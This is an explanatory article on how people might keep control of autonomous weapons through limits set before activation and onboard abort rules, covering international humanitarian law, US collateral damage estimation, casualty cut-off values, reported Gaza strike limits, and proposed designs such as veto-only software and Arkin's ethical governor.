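# Human control of autonomous weapons through limits set in advance and onboard abort decisions

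## What is control through limits set in advance?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person activates it by switching it on or launching it, and its sensors and software then determine what it strikes, where and when. A landmine that explodes under anything heavy enough fits this definition. More recent examples include guns that shoot down incoming missiles and small aircraft that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar.

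Control through limits set in advance is one proposed way for people to stay in charge of autonomous weapons. It splits the decision to attack between a commander and the weapon. Before activation, the commander approves limits on where and when the weapon may strike, what kinds of target it may attack and how many civilian deaths it may cause. After activation, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with those limits and either completes the attack or calls it off (an onboard abort). Governments and campaigners disagree about whether this amounts to meaningful human control, a disputed standard of human involvement that many of them want for every use of force.

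### Which weapons count as autonomous

Autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The definitions in use are similar, however. The US Department of Defense's 2023 definition, quoted by the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In Geneva, a group of government experts has spent several years drafting possible international rules, in a document known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adds "identify" to the Pentagon's "select and engage". A Senate bill in the U.S. Congress joins the same three verbs with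 "or", so it would cover weapons that perform only one of the tasks by themselves.

Under a short sub-paragraph of the Geneva expert group's draft, a weapon remains autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. This rules out the argument that the weapon selects nothing because the commander who set the limits contributed to the choice of target. In September 2026 the group's chair distinguished two cases, according to a United Nations transcript. People planning an attack have selected the target if they have picked out a particular enemy formation, but if they have named only a class of targets and the weapon finds members of that class itself, the weapon is autonomous. The group adopted its final report by consensus, according to another United Nations transcript. However, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)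 reported that the November conference that took up the matter ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Instead of a named target, the weapon carries a target profile, a stored set of sensor features that it treats as marking a target. In a 2019 paper for the British non-profit Article 36, Richard Moyes contrasted this with an ordinary gun or bomb, which a commander uses to apply force to a "where and when", judging that the enemy is at a certain place at a certain time. A weapon with a target profile applies force to a "what": its software analyses sensor data, and it strikes if the data fit the profile. The commander knows what kind of thing the weapon will hit, but not necessarily which one, where, or exactly when.

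The profile and the intended target never exactly match. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, whose profile might be anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms, which includes farmers as well as soldiers. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a civilian lorry would still set it off just as an army lorry would.

### Three arrangements

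Under strike-by-strike approval, a person looks at each target, chooses it and authorises the attack. Machines may still find candidates, track them and guide the missile. The Pentagon calls weapons used this way semi-autonomous, and they fall outside the definition above.

A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such a supervisor. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, most of them also operate where there are no civilians, and many are fixed in place. Supervision requires a working communications link and enough time for the supervisor to react.

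Under limits set in advance, the commander's last contribution comes at activation, and the weapon needs no further human input. This appeals to militaries because an enemy can defeat both of the other arrangements by jamming radio links. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, identifies operating where communications are degraded or denied as the main thing lethal autonomous weapons would make possible. Speed is another reason, since some engagements are over before a supervisor could intervene.

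These arrangements can overlap, since a supervised weapon can also have limits set in advance. The ICRC wants limits on every autonomous weapon. It also wants a human to be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon where that is feasible, and a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where it is not. The problem specific to the third arrangement is that no one is watching for situations that the people who set the limits did not foresee.

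### The sequence, with an example

A loitering munition is a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. For example, a commander might want to use one to destroy enemy air-defence vehicles.

Designers and military staff first choose the type of target. They build a profile of it, perhaps from the vehicle's shape, its heat and the signal from its radar, and set how confident a match must be before the weapon acts. Air-defence vehicles are a favourable choice because they are military by nature. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to such objects, which include tanks, radars and warships, because their legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. A civilian lorry that the enemy is using to carry troops is a lawful target only during that use, which a stored profile cannot detect.

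Next the commander sets the limits. The munition may search one fixed area for one hour, and expected civilian deaths may not exceed two. The munition can strike only once because striking destroys it. A weapon with several warheads, or a group of munitions launched together, would also need a limit on the number of strikes.

The last figure, the ceiling on civilian deaths, has a different source from the other limits. The GGE on LAWS draft lists target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements for states to restrict, but it sets no ceiling on civilian deaths. The ICRC would go further and keep these weapons out of any place where civilians are present. Numerical ceilings come from the staff procedures armed forces use to forecast civilian harm before a strike and decide who must approve it.

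The commander then activates the munition by launching it. It flies to the area and searches. After forty minutes, its sensors detect a vehicle that matches the profile, stopped beside a bus.

With strike-by-strike approval, an officer would now look at the image and ask who is on the bus. With supervision, the attack would begin unless an operator stopped it. With limits set in advance, the munition runs its own check and either strikes or aborts. The ICRC objects to calling that result a "decision" because, in its view, a human always makes the decision to attack, at launch. The word is shorthand for a program's output, and using it does not determine who is responsible.

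### What an abort may respond to

A weapon can abort an attack if the object does not match the target profile. For example, a closer pass may show that a supposed launcher is a crane. This check requires no new capability, because the software repeats the comparison that first led it to the object, with better data. Some weapons already do something similar. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition that breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting.

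A weapon can also abort when the permitted hour runs out or the vehicle drives across the boundary of the permitted area. This check needs only a clock and a navigation system, because it compares numbers and doesn't require interpreting a scene. It can still fail, for instance if an enemy feeds the weapon false position signals.

Expected civilian harm above the limit is by far the hardest abort trigger to assess. The target profile describes one kind of object, and the munition can ignore anything that does not resemble it. But to forecast civilian deaths, the munition must account for everything else nearby, including people, vehicles and buildings, and estimate what an explosion would do to each. Much of this may not be visible from the air.

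Suppose the blast would kill three in ten of the people aboard the bus. The expected toll is zero if the bus is empty and six if it carries twenty passengers. The munition's camera cannot show which is the case, so its software has to assign a probability to each. If it treats them as equally likely, the expected toll is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is above the limit of two, and the munition aborts. If it puts the chance of twenty passengers at one in four, the expected toll is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and the munition strikes. The camera image is the same both times, so the decision depends on an assumption about how often buses in that place at that hour have people in them, which somebody had to supply beforehand.

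An abort decision can be wrong in two ways. A missed abort is a strike that goes ahead although the true situation breaches a limit, for example because the bus was full. A false abort is an attack called off although it was within every limit. In that case the bus was empty, and the air-defence vehicle survives to shoot down aircraft. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Article 36 described the same tension in target profiles, where a very narrow profile may overlook real targets and a crude one risks hitting things nobody meant to attack.

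One way to avoid the forecast is not to count at all. Lieber Institute author Sari considers a weapon that disengages whenever an engagement would raise legal questions beyond its abilities. Such a munition would abort whenever it detected a bus. This option is the least technically demanding of those Sari discusses, but it makes the weapon less useful militarily, because it would have to abort for an empty parked car as well as for a crowd. A ceiling of two deaths is meant to preserve more of that usefulness, but it requires the munition to estimate something it may have no means of observing.

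### The legal rules

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever technology is used. The most important rules here are in Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). Not every state has joined it (Turkey told the Geneva group that it has not), but the ICRC considers the rules below to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

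Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), the people planning or ordering an attack must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if two conditions both hold at the time: it makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. In the example, a person or a system has to establish that the object is an air-defence vehicle.

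The proportionality rule appears in two articles. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate, and so prohibited, if the civilian harm expected from it would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires planners to refrain from launching such an attack. Neither article gives a number for how much harm is excessive. Two civilian deaths might be acceptable in an attack on a vehicle that is shielding a major offensive, but excessive in an attack on one that has broken down far from the fighting. The rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian property, so even the loss of an empty bus counts as harm.

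Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Article 57 makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for verification and the decision to launch, but it does not identify who must cancel an attack or to whom the facts must become apparent. That leaves some room to argue that a machine could carry out the duty to cancel. The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel continues, and that fitting a weapon with a technical safeguard such as self-deactivation does not in itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

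### Four assumptions

The model keeps the munition within the law, and within what its commander meant to permit, only if four things are true.

1. The limit is right. Two expected deaths must be an acceptable cost for any air-defence vehicle the munition might find, anywhere in the area, at any point in the hour. The ICRC puts the general requirement strictly: users must satisfy themselves at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it.

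2. The limit stays right after activation. Boulanin and colleagues observe that autonomous weapons let people decide to use force further ahead than traditional weapons do, on assumptions about circumstances at the time of attack. Those circumstances change. The offensive that made the vehicle worth destroying may end at minute thirty, and the munition will still be searching at minute forty. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, notes that the parties to a conflict cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm. A larger area or a longer search makes a relevant change more likely.

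3. The sensors can tell when a breach occurs. A correct limit is no help if the munition cannot detect the passengers. Darkness, weather and enemy deception may all affect what the sensors register, and a weapon tested on empty ranges may never have met a bus.

4. The weapon then does as designed. Having registered a breach, it must actually abort, which requires software, radio-frequency hardware and flight controls to work under attack from an enemy trying to make them fail. The ICRC names hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers, and regards any such system as inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Machine learning adds another, because a weapon that goes on learning after launch could alter the conditions under which it strikes. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission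 parameters without human intervention.

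## How is a limit on civilian harm set before an attack?

The ceiling of two civilian deaths in the loitering munition example would come from a staff procedure called collateral damage estimation. Armed forces developed it for attacks that people approve one at a time, against targets already found. The US version is public in unusual detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) revises their instruction 3160.01, first issued in 2009. The next edition, 3160.01C, is classified.

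The method starts with five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Could the weapon's effects reach civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards? Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the damage and still achieve the aim? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must a higher command decide?

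### Five levels of analysis

To answer them, an analyst works through up to five levels. At levels 1 to 4, the analyst looks up a radius for the weapon and draws it around the target. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's blast and fragments with its likely aiming error. If nothing civilian lies inside, the result is "low" and the analysis normally stops. If something does, the result is "high" and the analyst moves up a level, where a more exact description of the weapon and its surroundings usually shrinks the radius.

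| Level | What goes in | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target's identity, outline and any civilian use; civilian objects nearby; chemical, radiological and environmental hazards | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory |
| 2 | The largest radius for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
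| 4 | How nearby buildings are constructed; usually a fuze that delays the explosion until the warhead is underground or inside the target | That warhead, with those settings |
| 5 | The size of affected buildings and open areas, and how many people use them at different times | An attack at times when the forecast is within the casualty cut-off |

People can still be hurt when the result is "low". At levels 1 to 3, the radius marks the distance at which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and uses a threshold of less than 1 per cent structural damage from blast. Each successive level restricts the attacker more, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that these restrictions can increase the risk to the mission and to friendly forces.

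Level 5 is the only one that produces a number of people. Analysts use it when the first four levels cannot give a "low" result, and always when the target has a civilian as well as a military function or when human shields are present. For each affected building or open area, the formula is:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending on how exposed the people are. Population figures come from regional tables that list typical densities for homes, markets, schools and so on by day, by night and during special events. Better local intelligence can replace these figures.

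Suppose, with invented figures, that the air-defence vehicle is parked near a house and a small open-air market. The house has 3,000 square feet of floor space, and half of it lies in the outer part of the radius, where the factor is 0.25. At night the house holds four people per 1,000 square feet, so the forecast is 1.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 1.5 casualties. By day it holds one person per 1,000 square feet, and the forecast falls to about 0.4. The market covers 2,000 square feet, all of it exposed. It is empty at night but holds five people per 1,000 square feet by day, which adds 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 casualties. The analyst rounds up the totals to 11 casualties by day and 2 by night. If the cut-off is two, the result is "low" with the restriction "Night attack only".

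The commander's limits on time and casualties therefore both come from one calculation. Casualties here include the injured as well as the dead, although press accounts of such limits usually refer to deaths.

If the forecast is above the cut-off at every time of day, the target becomes "5 high". The decision then goes to the defence secretary or the president, unless standing orders have delegated it.

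### What the estimate leaves out

This calculation excludes people whose presence planners cannot reasonably predict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give cars passing on roads and people walking down the street as examples. Planners should study daily routines around the target and count gatherings they can foresee, such as rush-hour traffic or a football crowd. The bus in the earlier example, which happens to stop beside the vehicle at minute forty, would therefore not be counted, however many passengers it carried.

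The estimate also leaves out secondary explosions, because nobody can consistently predict what happens when a strike sets off stored ammunition or fuel. This gap matters for the munition because an air-defence vehicle carries missiles. The method also assumes that the weapon and its guidance system work as designed, so it does not account for malfunctions or unknown delivery errors. A casualty limit taken from such an estimate has all three gaps.

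People running a strike can partly close the first gap at the last moment. In a practice called "shift cold", US officials abort in the final seconds if, for example, a child walks into the target area, according to Reader Supported News' *Pete Hegseth's Hostility to Battlefield Restraint*. Nobody is watching in this way when a munition is out of radio contact, so its own sensors would have to detect the bus.

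The data also limit how accurate an estimate can be. Weapon effects vary with terrain, and on flat open ground the dangerous radius can be much larger than the published one. Population densities are general figures for a region, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody present the result as a precise "casualty count". If imagery of the area is more than 90 days old, the analyst has to tell the commander about the added risk. The Joint Chiefs also call estimates "perishable", because one refined with local intelligence is valid only while staff keep the target's identification and their knowledge of local routines up to date. That is difficult when a weapon is searching without a link to its headquarters.

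The order of the steps is a less obvious problem. In the US method, staff must identify the target first, and the analysis stops if they can't. According to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. In those cases, even a perfect forecast of the harm from striking the intended target doesn't apply to the actual attack. With the loitering munition, staff have to forecast the harm before any person or sensor has found the vehicle.

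The procedure for moving targets partly avoids this problem. An analyst can draw a circle around each civilian object near the target's possible route, instead of around the target itself. A strike inside any of those circles would count as "high", and one outside them all would count as "low". Staff could do the same for a whole search area and load the munition with a map of places where it must not strike. The map would cover fixed objects such as houses and markets, but not moving ones such as buses.

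### The casualty cut-off value

The US military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. The defence secretary or the president could set it for each operation in the rules of engagement, the orders that say when a force may use its weapons. If neither did, regional commanders could set their own. A strike expected to exceed the cut-off could still go ahead if someone senior enough agreed.

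Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told the trade publication Defense Daily that the idea of setting a limit in advance grew out of a missed opportunity. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car. A military lawyer in Florida refused permission to fire because the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar escaped. According to Gersten, US Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander whose limit was six could fire without debate if four bystanders were present. On this account, the limit was meant at least partly to make strikes easier to approve.

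During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any planned airstrike thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved, according to a July 2003 New York Times report archived by CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq. *Off Target*, Human Rights Watch's 2003 study of civilian casualties in the invasion, reported the same threshold. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, called the requirement for Rumsfeld's approval "pretty much pro forma".

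The threshold may still have affected planning. In an email quoted in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007), Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the war, wrote that about 300 targets had forecasts above 30 in January 2003. Planners can lower a forecast by changing the weapon, its fuze, the angle of attack or the time of day, which might explain much of the difference between 300 targets and 50 requests.

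The cut-off later fell sharply, to zero for most targets during much of the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria under President Obama, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reported that an official investigation had found that a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, breached the "NCV = 0" standard. Commanders could also request a higher cut-off. Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke the head of Central Command at night to request a value of 15, and that the answer was yes "100 times out of 100".

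The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from US doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed, arguing that a low number forces commanders to think about civilians and that civilian harm falls when the number is lowered. David Deptula, a retired general, thought the zero standard went far beyond what the law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Removing the cut-off value from doctrine would not by itself stop a commander from writing a number into the orders for a particular operation, and such orders are often secret.

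More recently, the United States has loosened other restraints. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, broadened the categories of target and, in 2025, ended a programme that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack. During the 2026 war with Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement", though he later emphasised precautions, according to The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* (2026).

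A cut-off would work differently in an autonomous weapon. Gersten had to make a phone call when he reached the number. A munition without a communications link cannot do that, so it must either abort or ignore the limit. The limit becomes stricter than it was for human commanders in that nobody can grant an exception, but looser below the cut-off, because no officer judges whether the individual strike justifies even one death.

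### Numerical limits in Gaza

The most detailed published account of a high numerical limit in use concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reported that Israel's military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas-led attack. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Because people approved these strikes, they are evidence about limits rather than about autonomous weapons.

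The authority covered targets of low military importance. According to passages of the investigation quoted by Political Wire, a US news site, the military could now strike ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, whereas it had previously struck them only when they were alone outside. The Times reported that the military accepted a risk to more than 100 civilians for some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, and that an order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The military also removed a cumulative daily limit, according to a Reuters summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

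The same investigation found that the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians for these approvals, according to *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters report carried by Nukta. If that is right, the limit of 20 was less precise than it looked, because an officer could comply with it on paper even if far more people were in the building.

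The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods, according to a wire report in Country News. The figures for the orders all come from one newspaper's investigation, so repetition by other outlets does not corroborate them. Airwars separately documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. That count indicates how deadly the bombing was, but checking whether officers stayed within the limit would also require the forecast for each strike. Critics also argue that numerical limits come to be treated as permission to cause harm up to the limit.

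### How accurate are the forecasts?

Checking a forecast means finding out how many civilians died in the strike and comparing that number with the one predicted. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon do this properly. He said the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan had investigated on the ground, but that this stopped in 2015. The Pentagon replied that civilian deaths have too many causes for statistics on any one estimation tool to be practical.

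Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, rejected that. He told Defense Daily that such statistics were both practical and needed because of "differences we observe between predicted and actual collateral damage outcomes". Lewis was well placed to know, but his statement gives neither the size of the differences nor their usual direction. Garlasco thought the forecasts could be too high or too low, so commanders might be holding back unnecessarily in some places and killing more people than they expected in others. He recalled that planners in 2003 had relied on old Iraqi census figures, which built a bias into their models.

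Human Rights Watch's fieldwork in Iraq found that pre-planned strikes on government facilities in 2003 generally caused few civilian casualties. Planners had made thorough estimates of civilian harm and used only precision-guided weapons, but most of the buildings were also in areas closed to the public, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a crowded street. Human Rights Watch also found that the US military could locate other targets only to within a 100-metre radius. With a location that imprecise, an estimate could be centred on the wrong building and be of little use to a commander.

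The best-documented failure is a strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017. US forces dropped one delayed-fuze bomb on a building where two snipers were on the second floor. It killed the snipers but also set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. According to documents described by Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. The strike involved two of the gaps in the manual, because the planners had missed the occupants and the method makes no allowance for secondary explosions.

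A commander who sets a limit of two would want to know how often a forecast of two has turned out to be ten, but the evidence above does not provide an error rate. Calculating one may also be getting harder. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

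### Why one number cannot settle proportionality

An estimate is a forecast, such as two casualties at night. A cut-off is a rule about who approves an attack, and proportionality is a judgement about whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The cut-off and proportionality are easy to confuse because the fifth question in the US method covers both excess and higher approval. French doctrine is more explicit about the role of the forecast, which CICDE (2014), the French joint centre for military doctrine, presents as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

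The philosopher Zając (2023) also separates the forecast from the judgement. He argues that software could forecast harm at least as well as human analysts, because the task is essentially physics. That seems right for blast and fragments, but less so for the number of people asleep in a house, which depends on population data. He also argues that military advantage can almost never be expressed as a number.

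Suppose the munition in the example is searching for radars and finds one of two that are the same model and both fit the target profile. Radar A guides the missiles covering a river crossing that friendly troops must use that night. Radar B belongs to a battery whose launchers are already wrecked.

| Situation | Forecast casualties | Result with a limit of two | Judgement against military advantage |
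|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A, near a small house | 2 | Strike | Probably proportionate |
| Radar A, near a larger house | 4 | Abort | Possibly still proportionate |
| Radar B, near a small house | 2 | Strike | Probably excessive |

Under this limit, the decision is the same for both radars beside the small house, although the case for attacking them is very different. Raising the limit to four would allow the attack on Radar A beside the larger house, but would also allow twice as much harm in an attack on Radar B. Lowering it to zero would protect the people near Radar B, but would leave Radar A working whenever anyone lived nearby. No single limit works for both radars because the number does not reflect what each attack would achieve.

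Zając proposes giving each type of military hardware a "price tag", the level of civilian harm that a commander accepts in advance for destroying it. A radar and a supply lorry could then have different limits, but A and B are the same model and would have the same one. He intends the approach for conventional wars of attrition, where losing one vehicle matters roughly as much as losing another. Whether anyone can lawfully set such a limit before activation remains contentious.

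## How would a weapon decide to call off its own attack?

A limit only has an effect if software on the weapon applies it. The main published designs differ in how much the software has to work out. The least demanding calls off the attack at any sign of civilians, and the most demanding compares expected civilian harm with the military value of the target. The loitering munition from the earlier example can be used to test each design. It has found an air-defence vehicle beside a bus that may be empty or carry twenty passengers. The commander has set a limit of two expected deaths.

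### Abort on any sign of civilians

Under the simplest rule, the munition aborts if its sensors detect a sign of civilians within reach of the warhead. This in effect sets the limit on civilian deaths at zero, so the software doesn't need to count civilians or have information about why the target matters.

People still have to decide what counts as a sign of civilians, how far from the target the software should look, and how sure it must be before it treats a shape as a person. If the software aborts whenever it estimates more than a 5 per cent chance that a civilian is present, lowering that threshold to 1 per cent would prevent some missed aborts but cause more false ones. The rule does not protect people the sensors cannot detect, such as a family asleep indoors, unless houses also count as a sign of civilians.

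Zając, who proposed the "price tags" for military hardware, also considers a version of this rule in which a weapon refrains from any attack that may cause more than negligible civilian harm. Felling one tree in a dense forest or leaving a pothole in a country road would be negligible, but injuring someone or making a building uninhabitable would not. The rule has to allow negligible harm because the law treats every non-military object as civilian, so almost any explosion on land damages something civilian.

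Zając argues that such a weapon would still be useful in most naval combat, almost all air combat, and land combat in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso had objected that such restrictions would produce a "pointlessly expensive piece of weaponry". Zając replies that one machine can have several modes. A fighter jet could carry a pilot for complicated ground attacks, fly by remote control on other missions, and switch to autonomy only where there are no civilians.

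That reply is less convincing for the loitering munition, which has no cockpit and targets vehicles on land, often near roads and towns. It aborts when its target is beside the bus, whether or not anyone is aboard the bus, so it also calls off some attacks that proportionality would allow.

Because the munition carries no crew, it can reduce this drawback by taking risks that a crewed aircraft would avoid, such as flying lower for a better look or circling until the bus leaves. Zając also suggests pairing the rule with an attempt to contact a commander. Even a link too weak for remote control might carry a short message with the weapon's forecast of civilian harm, and the commander could then decide.

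### A machine that can only veto

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a different kind of check, which they call minimally-just AI. People choose the target through normal military procedures and order the strike. Software in the weapon then checks for a short list of things the law protects, including symbols such as the Red Cross, protected sites, signs of surrender and people too badly wounded to fight. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, the weapon overrides the order and follows a failsafe instruction. The software cannot choose a target or start an attack.

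Galliott and Scholz had existing weapons in mind. They want to prevent events such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses, or a missile striking a Red Cross facility. They also suggest loading the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites into weapons, and they would like governments to make such a veto a recommended standard in the legal reviews that new weapons must pass.

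Galliott and Scholz think a machine that can only veto attacks needs less justification than one that also works out when force is permissible. The second kind, which they call maximally just, has to turn moral values into rules, interpret a wide range of inputs and resolve conflicts between interests. An error at any of these steps could lead it to kill someone. If the veto software misses a red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software, and if it sees one that isn't there, the target survives. The list of things that trigger a veto is short and hard-coded, so the machine interprets less and its behaviour stays closer to what its designers intended. Galliott and Scholz conclude that militaries have a moral duty to develop the veto-only machine, whereas the maximally just one is optional at best and could be unethical.

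This argument understates the harm a false abort can do. If the target is a launcher about to fire on a town, sparing it may kill more people than the strike would have. Zając cites the legal scholar Maziar Homayounnejad, who holds that individual combatants and small-unit commanders should not halt an attack on their own unless the civilian harm would be extreme, because they don't know how much the target matters to the wider plan. The veto software has even less information than they do. Commanders who trust the veto might also order strikes they would otherwise have refused. If the software then failed to detect a red cross, civilians would be worse off than without it.

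The argument also depends on a person having chosen the target and looked at its surroundings, which is why the veto responds only to unexpected objects. If planners know that the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition store, they can decide about it beforehand, and the symbol will not stop the attack. With the loitering munition, nobody has examined the place where it finds the vehicle, so every protected object there is unexpected, and the veto has no human judgement about this particular strike to back up. Adding the same software to the munition would still be better than adding nothing, but the claim that it needs little justification would apply only to the veto, not to the weapon's own choice of target.

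An ordinary bus carries no protected symbol, so the munition would strike it no matter how many passengers were aboard, unless designers had added passenger vehicles to the list of objects that trigger an abort. The example of the train on the bridge suggests that Galliott and Scholz would want some such addition. But each ordinary civilian object added to the list brings the design closer to aborting on any sign of civilians.

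An Australian company has built a system on these foundations, though it warns a person instead of vetoing the attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, including Scholz, 2022) describes how the company developed the system, Athena AI, with government funding from 2018. The software looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts an operator when a person or object is protected from attack. The operator can also see the probability of blast damage and the software's confidence level for each label. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions on limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the developers review every six months. The article describes the design process but gives no error rates.

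Warnings help only if they change what people do. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra used Athena AI in simulated battlefield scenarios in which participants decided whether to shoot, with or without the software's labels on screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels had no significant effect, good or bad, at least in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. The labels could add more when people have a poor view, such as a blurry aerial image of a bus. The experiment also does not show how well an automatic veto would work, because participants were free to ignore the labels.

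### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a more ambitious check. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He planned to survey the opinions of soldiers, roboticists and policymakers in the first year, design the system in the second and produce a proof of concept in the third. From 2007, Arkin published the design as the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

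The governor sits between the software that plans a robot's actions and the robot's weapons, and it checks every proposal to fire. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it as a prototype in an overview of their laboratory's work on machine ethics. It works in four steps.

1. It turns sensor readings and mission information into statements, such as "the target is an air-defence vehicle" or "the target is in a cemetery".
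2. It compares these statements with forbidding constraints, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligating constraint, an instruction that requires an attack on this kind of target in this situation. If there is none, the robot does not fire.
4. It estimates collateral damage for different combinations of weapon, aim and release position. It looks for one that is likely to destroy the target with as little civilian harm as possible, within what the military necessity of the target allows. If no combination is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

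The conditions combine as follows:

fire = (no forbidding constraint violated) AND (at least one obligating constraint satisfied) AND (an acceptable way to attack exists)

The default is therefore not to fire, which protects people when the instructions are incomplete. If the munition detects a type of vehicle that the instructions don't mention, no obligating constraint covers it and the munition aborts. But the default doesn't protect people when evidence is missing. If the camera cannot show the passengers on the bus and no one has supplied an assumption about them, the first step produces no statement about them, and the later steps proceed as if the bus were empty.

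The fourth step also needs a rule for how much harm a given target justifies. Zając notes that Arkin proposed a five-by-four matrix for matching levels of harm with levels of military advantage. Zając thinks the matrix only moves the vagueness of "excessive" into the categories, because somebody still has to decide which level a particular radar belongs to.

A human operator can override the governor by stopping an attack it permits or by ordering one it blocks, but only while the munition is in radio contact. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan discuss the implications of such overrides and present a prototype "responsibility advisor", a companion program meant to make people's responsibility for lethal force explicit before the mission begins. *Communications of the ACM* adds that the system would message military lawyers so they could review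 the event afterwards.

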